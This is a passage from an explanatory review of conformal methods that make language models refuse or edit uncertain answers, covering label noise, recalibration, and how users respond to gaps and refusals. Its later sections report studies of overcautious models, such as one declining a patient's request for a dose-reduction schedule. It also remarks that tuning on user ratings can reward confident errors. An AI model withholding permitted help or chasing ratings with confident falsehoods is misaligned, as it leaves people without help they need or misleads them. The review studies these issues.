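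The method still controls only an average. Lee and colleagues mixed two sets of factual questions in streams of 60,000, again with a 10% target. GPT-5.4's error rate was 7.0% when the harder set made up 20% of a steady stream and 13.8% when it made up 80%. Regardless of the mixture, the error rate was roughly 16% to 21% on the harder set and 5% to 7% on the easier one.

Missing feedback is harder to handle for edited answers. A thumbs-down shows that the remaining text contains an error, but not which claim is wrong. The grade also applies to every more lenient threshold, since those would have kept the same false claim, but it doesn't show whether a stricter threshold would have removed it. Asking users to mark each claim would solve this, but most would not do it, and many lack the knowledge to. ExAUL also assumes that it gets a grade for every answer shown, but users often leave without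 giving one.

A developer could send a random sample of answers, including refused answers and deleted claims, to paid annotators instead of relying on users. This gives unbiased information about what the system withheld, but the cost grows with the sample.

### Errors in the labels

A 10% target limits only the errors that the labeller would recognise. In one example, Hu and colleagues count it as a success when CoFact removes "open-source" from a description of the program Visual Studio Code. Microsoft publishes most of the program's code under an open-source licence but distributes the finished product under a different one, so two careful annotators could label the claim differently.

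Let e be the true error rate among the answers shown, a the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of right answers that it rejects. The error rate according to the judge is

e(1 − a) + (1 − e)b.

If the judge accepts one wrong answer in five and makes no other mistakes, a measured error rate of 10% means a true rate of 12.5%. If it also rejects 5% of right answers, the true rate is only 6.7%. The two kinds of mistake shift the measured rate in opposite directions, so a developer can't tell from the judge's overall accuracy whether the system is safe.

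Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.4 nano to provide the feedback in their question-answering experiments. It agreed with human labels on 91.69% of about 4,300 answers. If the disagreement rate is the same among the answers shown, a measured error rate of 10% could mean a rate anywhere from 1.7% to 18.3% under human labels. The rate is probably well inside that range, because some disagreements likely raise the measured error rate while others lower it.

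Random mistakes mostly make the system withhold more, as Atabuzzaman and colleagues found for image descriptions. Salem and colleagues flipped some of the calibration labels for Qwen's answers to the science questions, again with a 10% target:

| Labels flipped | Answer rate | Error rate among answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% |

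With 10% of labels flipped, even a perfect set of answers would appear to have a 10% error rate, so almost no threshold can pass.

Claim filters are more sensitive to labeling noise. If an annotator has a 5% chance of marking each true claim as false, about 40% of fully correct ten-claim answers will appear to contain an error. The filter then needs a much stricter threshold.

Judges that accept wrong statements are more dangerous, because they make the system too lenient without a visible sign. The risk is greatest when the judge and the model make the same error. The model gives a false claim a high score, the judge labels it true, and the developer sets the threshold without counting the error. A judge with access to a reliable reference is less likely to make this mistake than one that relies on memory.

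The main fix is to have people check a sample of the judge's decisions and estimate a and b separately. Lee, Kim and colleagues' entailment method for whole answers goes further by including the labelling model's mistakes in its bound. Both need human labels, and a small sample can easily miss the wrong answers that the judge accepts, which may be rare.

### Changes that require recalibration

A threshold is valid only for the system that produced the calibration scores, and changing the prompt can invalidate it. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen with a standard prompt, then reused it with two others. A more formal wording had little effect, and the error rate among the answers shown was 7.8%. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised the error rate to 20.3%, twice the target. Recalibration lowered it to 6.7%, but the answer rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

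A new model, even a compressed version of the same one, can make different errors and give different scores to the same errors. When Salem and colleagues stored Gemma's parameters with 4 bits each instead of 16, and recalibrated, its answer rate fell from 29.4% to 5.8%, although its accuracy before refusals dropped by less than four points. They recommend recalibrating after any change of precision. Developers who use a commercial model through the provider's servers should stay on a fixed version if they can, since an unannounced update would have the same effect.

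Changing the retrieval source can change the model's answers, the text an entailment scorer compares the claims with, and, if "true" means "supported by the source", the labels. For example, if a hospital replaces its drug reference with a newer edition, an unchanged statement about a dose could go from true to false. The developer then has to relabel old calibration answers as well as rescore them.

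Claim-level systems have more parts that can change than systems that withhold whole responses. A new splitter can change how many claims an answer is split into, and therefore the chance that a false one passes. The ordinary guarantee doesn't cover the merger, which combines the remaining claims into the final text, so a developer who replaces it should check that text separately.

Recalibration for whole answers doesn't always need a large dataset. Salem and colleagues moved Llama from a broad multiple-choice exam to the science questions. With 25 labelled examples from the new set, no threshold could pass at a 10% target and 95% confidence. The system answered 27.7% of questions with 50 examples, 55.9% with 100, and 70.4% with 500. Including old data can make the result worse, since adding the old exam questions to those 500 examples reduced the answer rate to 41.7%.

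Some changes are not announced, so a developer also needs to grade a random sample of answers while the system is running. If the true error rate is 10%, a sample of 100 shown answers will contain 16 or more errors only about 4% of the time, so that result is a good reason to recalibrate. Someone who repeats this test every week will eventually get a false alarm, which leads to some unnecessary labelling. A monitor like Kotte's avoids most false alarms by accounting for repeated checks, but it requires more evidence before it raises an alarm.

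## What the user receives and can act on

A system can meet its error target and still leave its user worse off, because the target measures only false statements, and the user often has to make a decision with part of the answer missing.

### When refusing is worth its cost

Suppose a user loses L by acting on a wrong answer and c by having to find the answer elsewhere. If an answer has a chance p of being wrong, the average loss is pL if it is shown and c if it is withheld, so refusing is better when p is greater than c/L. Chow's rule has the same form, with the loss from an error set to 1.

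Someone who wants to know which of two films is longer can look it up in a minute. If a wrong answer wastes four minutes, the system should refuse only when the chance of error exceeds 25%. Someone who wants to know whether another dose of a painkiller is safe can call a pharmacist in ten minutes. If they would give up 10,000 minutes (about a week) to avoid the harm from a wrong dose, the system should refuse whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.1%.

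Suppose the system receives 100 questions of each kind. For both kinds, 80 answers have a 2% chance of being wrong and the other 20 have a 20% chance. The table shows the expected total time lost, in minutes.

| What the system shows | Error rate among answers shown | Cost for film questions | Cost for dose questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 answers | 5.6% | 22 | 56,000 |
| The 80 more reliable answers | 2% | 26 | 16,200 |
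| Nothing | No answers shown | 100 | 1,000 |

No single target for selective risk gives the lowest loss on both film and dose questions. A 6% target lets the system show every answer, which is the best choice for films but the worst for doses. Lowering the target to 0.1% makes the system withhold every answer, which is best for doses but more than quadruples the loss on film questions.

Even a target chosen for one kind of question only approximates the rule, because the target limits the average error rate and the rule applies to each answer. If a wrong answer about a film wasted ten minutes instead of four, the cut-off would be 10%. The system should then withhold the 20 doubtful answers, even though showing every answer would keep the average error rate at 5.6%.

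A developer can set different targets for questions according to their stakes, but someone has to estimate those stakes. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès propose loosening the target for difficult questions to keep more text. This can conflict with setting targets by stakes, since an obscure medical question may be both difficult and high-stakes.

The rule also assumes that the other source is always right. If it is wrong with probability r, the expected loss from refusing is c + rL, and the cut-off rises to c/L + r. A pharmacist who is wrong once in 200 calls would raise the cut-off for doses from 0.1% to 0.6%. If the user has no other source, c becomes the loss from acting without an answer. When that loss is as high as L, refusing never helps.

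Editing adds a third option. Suppose an edited answer reduces the effort of finding the rest from c to d. Let q be the chance that the user does the wrong thing because of what remains in the answer. Editing is better than refusing when q is less than (c − d)/L. If an edited answer about the painkiller shortens the call from ten minutes to four, q must be below 0.06%. False claims and missing ones can both contribute to q, but claim-level guarantees limit only the false ones.

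### True statements that mislead

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tests eight models on 230 questions about over-the-counter medicines. One example is whether someone who took 650 mg of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, at 8 a.m. can take another dose now. One version of the prompt lists what the model has to check: the strength of the drug, the proposed dose, earlier doses, the time since the last dose, the 24-hour total, and any decisive information that is missing. Leaving out one of these can reverse the decision.

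Suppose a label allows two caplets every six hours and no more than six in 24 hours. A model gives the interval correctly but writes that the daily limit is eight. The filter correctly deletes the false limit. The remaining instruction is true, but someone who follows it day and night takes eight caplets in 24 hours, the same number the deleted limit allowed.

A filter can also delete true claims that the reader needed. *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2025) introduced Conformal-RAG, a claim filter for systems that retrieve documents. It multiplies each document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim and uses the highest product as the claim's score, which measures relevance more directly than truth.

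One test question asks how soon someone can take Tylenol after a cocktail. At a 75% factuality target, the threshold was 0.257, so the filter removed a claim that no exact waiting time is specified (score 0.231) and kept a claim that the UK's National Health Service considers a small amount of alcohol usually safe with the drug (score 0.472). Raising the target to 90% cannot lower the threshold, so the first claim would still be removed, and the second would be kept only if the threshold were no higher than 0.472.

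Feng and colleagues describe the removed claim as true but irrelevant. That is debatable, because the user asked how soon, and the statement that there is no fixed waiting time comes close to answering that. Someone who reads only the reassurance may conclude that there is no need to wait. The consequences could be worse if the original answer also told heavy drinkers to ask a doctor first and the filter removed that warning.

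Warnings and exceptions may be especially likely to fall below a threshold. A model might mention an exception in only two of five samples, which would give the exception a low agreement score. Exact limits are also easier to get wrong than general advice, so a good confidence score should usually be lower for them.

Medical evaluations increasingly count omissions as errors. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 100 clinical cases with 1,000 variants, for which 29 physicians judged the benefit or harm of individual actions. It measures the harm of inaction by including a comparison with doing nothing. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, cites an evaluation by Wu and colleagues (2025) of 31 models on 100 real specialist consultations, in which 76.6% of the clinical errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test or a drug. The models' answers were unfiltered, so this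 figure excludes any omissions a filter would add.

A developer could try to extend the guarantee to omissions by setting the loss to 1 if the text contains a false claim or lacks a required warning. A stricter threshold can then increase the loss by removing the warning, so ordinary conformal risk control no longer applies. If an empty answer also counts as lacking the warning, even the strictest threshold may miss the risk target.

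A simpler fix is to link each permission to its limits, so that the system keeps "two caplets every six hours" only if it also keeps the daily limit. The original guarantee still holds, because removing more claims can't make the remaining ones false. But a person or a model has to identify which limits belong to which permissions, and the rule won't remove a permission if the original answer never stated its limit.

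### Whether enough is left to answer the question

A filtered answer may keep some claims and still not answer the question. Chen and colleagues therefore measure more than the non-empty rate, which is the share of outputs with any claims left. They also measure sufficient correctness, the share of outputs that contain enough correct information, judged against a reference text, to recover the answer. Conditional sufficient correctness is the same share among questions whose unfiltered answers were sufficient.

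Suppose 80 of 100 answers are sufficient before filtering and 60 are sufficient afterwards. Sufficient correctness is 60%, and the conditional version, which counts only answers that were sufficient before filtering, is 60/80, or 75%. The filter made 20 answers insufficient, and the other 20 were already insufficient.

Chen and colleagues found that, at a 5% error target, the conditional measure was always at least as high as the unconditional one. This nearly always follows, because a filter only removes claims and can't add missing information. The gap was wider for mathematics problems and search queries than for biographies, probably because more of the original answers to those questions were insufficient. On the biographies, the filter kept few true claims at strict targets, whichever type of score it used. Giving the scorer the reference text helped most at these targets, where it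 raised the non-empty rate.

These measures can still miss a dangerous omission. "Two caplets every six hours" is enough to answer a question about the interval between doses, even if the daily limit has been removed. GPT-5 nano also judged sufficiency, so those judgements may contain errors.

Rehman and Yeh give figures for a range of targets. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B used ordinary retrieval to answer questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one document. The last column is the product of their published rates.

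| Factuality target | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers that were fully supported | All answers with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.4% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 19.0% |
| 90% | 61.1% | 41.3% | 85.2% | 9.1% |
| 95% | 21.0% | 11.1% | 88.5% | 2.4% |

Tightening the target from 90% to 95% prevents about seven faulty answers per 100 questions but leaves 40 more questions unanswered. By the cost rule, this is worthwhile only if a faulty answer is more than about six times as bad as having to look elsewhere. For the film questions, where the ratio is four, the stricter target would do more harm than good. For the dose questions, where it is 1,000, even the 95% target is much too loose. The calculation treats every non-empty answer as complete, which makes the looser target look better than it is, because the filter had already removed more than half of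 the claims.

A better score can greatly reduce the share of claims removed. At an 85% target on biographies, Conformal-RAG removed 8.9% of claims, while a filter based on a language model's own confidence removed 86.8%. GPT-4o both wrote the answers and labelled the claims in that test, so human labels might give a different gap.

### What people do with gaps, hedges and refusals

The same doubtful claim can reach the user in several forms. In the table, the model wrote that the daily limit is eight caplets, and the system gave this claim a low score.

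| Form | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Silent deletion | Take two caplets every six hours. |
| Marked gap | Take two caplets every six hours. (Daily limit removed because the system could not confirm it.) |
| Hedge | Take two caplets every six hours. The daily limit is probably eight. |
| Refusal with a referral | I can't confirm a safe dose. Please check the label or ask a pharmacist. |

A reader who isn't told that a sentence was deleted has no reason to look for a daily limit. Many people would not check unprompted. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global survey in which 66% of employees relied on language model outputs without checking their accuracy.

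Only some readers may also act on prompts to check an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average source-clicking rate of 63.8% in a study where participants thought aloud as they worked, but 25.8% in an online experiment. The online figure is probably closer to ordinary use, because describing each step to a researcher may make people more careful.

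The best evidence on marked gaps comes from a medical experiment without a language model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI model gave separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, each of which had its own treatment. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores and 134 to see a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the doubtful ones. The system hid every wrong prediction, and about 11% of the predictions it hid were correct.

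For the conditions with doubtful predictions, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with the predictions. Hiding the predictions recovered only part of this loss. It also changed the kind of mistake clinicians made, because those who saw the message failed to treat conditions significantly more often than they had without AI. This effect was strongest among those who had not used AI clinically before.

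One possible explanation is that clinicians took a missing score as weak evidence against the disease. But before they could continue, they had to confirm that the model might or might not have predicted the disease. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison with them. The order can't explain differences between the two randomised groups.

Jabbour and colleagues contrast their design with a 2022 study by Bondi and colleagues, in which the system either showed its whole output or withheld it, as a system that refuses whole responses does. Their own system withheld some predictions and left others visible, which is closer to an edited answer with marked gaps. Their results cast doubt on a common assumption in simulations of refusal, that people who receive no prediction decide as well as they would without the system. If that assumption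 is wrong, the true penalty for refusing is higher than c.

Highlighting doubtful text is a milder alternative to removing it. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which highlighting possible hallucinations helped people treat answers more cautiously. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may assume someone has checked the text without highlights. The risk is greatest for errors that a model repeats in every sample, because consistency scores leave them unmarked. The warning is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it applies equally to marked gaps, which can make the surrounding text look verified.

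In another experiment that Nahar and colleagues cite, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a model's answers and their reliance on them. Lower reliance helps only if the hedges appear mostly on wrong claims, because a hedge on every sentence would make people doubt the true statements as well.

Nahar and colleagues studied refusals in an experiment with 599 adults in the United States. Each participant rated 18 responses to general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the responses were refusals. The remaining answers were, by design, half true and half false.

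On a five-point scale, participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones, but they were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were two refusals. With four refusals, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Participants rated the refusing system's other answers as no more accurate than those from a system that never refused.

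Given these ratings, developers who tune systems on user feedback risk rewarding confident errors over honest refusals. The ratings do not show that the errors left users better off, because participants had nothing at stake in the answers and the study did not measure whether they went on to look elsewhere. None of the refusals suggested where to look, so the study provides little evidence about refusals that refer users to other sources.

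A reason for refusing can be useful to the user. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained to decline unanswerable questions and then explain what makes them unanswerable. It matched or beat much larger models without this training. But the conformal guarantee does not cover a reason that the model writes after calibration, and that reason may be false. A fixed message chosen by the developer avoids that risk but is less specific.

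Conformal prediction sets offer the user several candidate answers. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set does not indicate which answers are more credible, so it is hard to predict how even a fully rational person would use it. Similarly, in edited text, a claim that barely passed the threshold looks the same as one that every sample supported.

None of the experiments described here showed people text edited by a conformal filter. The findings on deferral, highlighting and hedging suggest what might happen, but it is still unknown how often readers notice a silent deletion or act wrongly because of one.

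### Usable partial answers in medicine and law

A partial answer is usable if the reader can choose the right action without the missing claims, or at least knows which claim to look for. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, use a similar criterion for AI agents, which should ask a question only when the answer would change their choice. For example, if the same apartment is best under every preference a group might have, the agent doesn't need to ask about those preferences.

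In an invented legal case, a tenant who has received an eviction order asks a model what to do. The model's answer is that the tenant can appeal, that the deadline is 14 days, and that an appeal does not stop the eviction unless the tenant also asks the court to suspend it. The system rates the deadline as too uncertain and deletes it.

If the order arrived yesterday, the tenant's best action is to file now, whether the deadline is 10 or 14 days. The remaining text supports this as long as the tenant knows there is a deadline. But if the order arrived 11 days ago, the tenant needs the missing number to know whether an appeal is still possible. A usable answer would say that there is a short deadline, that the system could not confirm its length, and that the court office can. Deleting the statement about suspension would be worse, because the tenant might file on time and still lose the home.

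Rewording the deadline more vaguely can also mislead the user. A tenant who has 14 days to file but reads "You have less than a month" may wait three weeks and miss the deadline. The statement is still true, and it meets the logical requirement that a broader claim follow from the narrower one. Vaguer wording for limits and deadlines therefore needs to err on the safe side. "File this week" does this, although it is advice and no longer simply a broader version of the original claim.

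Models do not reliably judge whether missing information matters. Li and colleagues tested four of them on 4,320 problems in scheduling, apartment choice and two kinds of allocation. GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response 92.6% of the time, but 303 of its 321 errors came on problems where it already had enough information to act. More explicit instructions about what to include in a response reduced such errors considerably. These were formal problems with exact solutions, so the results may not apply to medical or legal advice.

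In a harder case, from medicine, the missing part is the one the user asked for. In a scenario by Gringras, a patient has taken 2 mg of alprazolam, a sedative, three times a day for three years. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the family doctor won't prescribe the drug, and the next appointment is six weeks away. The patient has enough pills for ten days, and stopping suddenly can cause seizures. The patient asks how to reduce the dose safely.

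Claude Opus declined to give the patient a schedule in all five graded replies, though it did warn against stopping suddenly, list signs of an emergency, and suggest ways to get a short-term prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about a similar patient, all five replies included a schedule. Harm from omission, scored from 0 to 4, averaged 2.0 for the replies to the patient and 0.2 for the replies to the psychiatrist.

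The patient's version is a usable partial answer for someone who can get a prescription from a pharmacist or an emergency department. For someone who can't, it lacks the essential part. Including a schedule would also carry risks. Two of the five replies to the psychiatrist received a mark for harmful content, and in the benchmark's reference answer, a ten-day plan is an incomplete emergency measure because ten days is too short to complete the reduction safely.

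### Other sources of help

The argument for refusing to answer is that it sends users to someone who knows better. This argument is most persuasive when users can't spot errors themselves. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) notes that patients may lack the expertise to assess medical advice, and that a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction can be life-threatening. Nahar and colleagues cite a study in which users accepted more than half of the answers that an AI-generated persona made up for unanswerable questions.

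In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians did better when the system hid wrong predictions than when it showed them, which supports withholding. But they had medical training and the full case notes, so they could make the decision themselves. A patient who receives a refusal has to find that expertise elsewhere. None of these studies measured whether refusals lead people to seek help, so the main argument for refusing lacks direct evidence.

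A correct answer doesn't guarantee a good decision. Gringras describes a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which people who used language models did no better than a control group, although the models alone correctly identified 94.9% of the medical conditions. Partial answers may therefore help less than their accuracy suggests.

Some people have no one else to ask and would have to guess without an imperfect answer, which is an argument for showing them partial answers. IatroBench gives some evidence that cautious models withhold useful information from these users. Across 22 matched pairs of scenarios and five models, the average harm from omission was 0.38 points higher when the question came from a patient than from a doctor.

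That figure needs caution because the two versions of each scenario also differed in wording and in at least one clinical detail, and Gringras chose scenarios in which safety training conflicts with good care. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the replies, including its own. With Gemini 3 Flash as a second judge, the average gap was smaller, at 0.22, and only 0.06 for Opus. The models also held back because of safety training, not low confidence scores, so the study illustrates what users can lose when answers are withheld but does not measure the effect of a conformal threshold.

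Of the replies that Opus rated as causing omission harm, Gemini rated 86.6% as causing none. Gringras attributes this to Gemini's scoring rules, under which a refusal that directs the user to practical help can score no more than 1. Two physicians who used the same rules agreed with Gemini about as well as with each other, or better. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a referral is worth, which depends on who receives it. Advice to see a psychiatrist may be enough for someone with an appointment tomorrow, but it does little for a patient whose pills will run out a month before the first available appointment.
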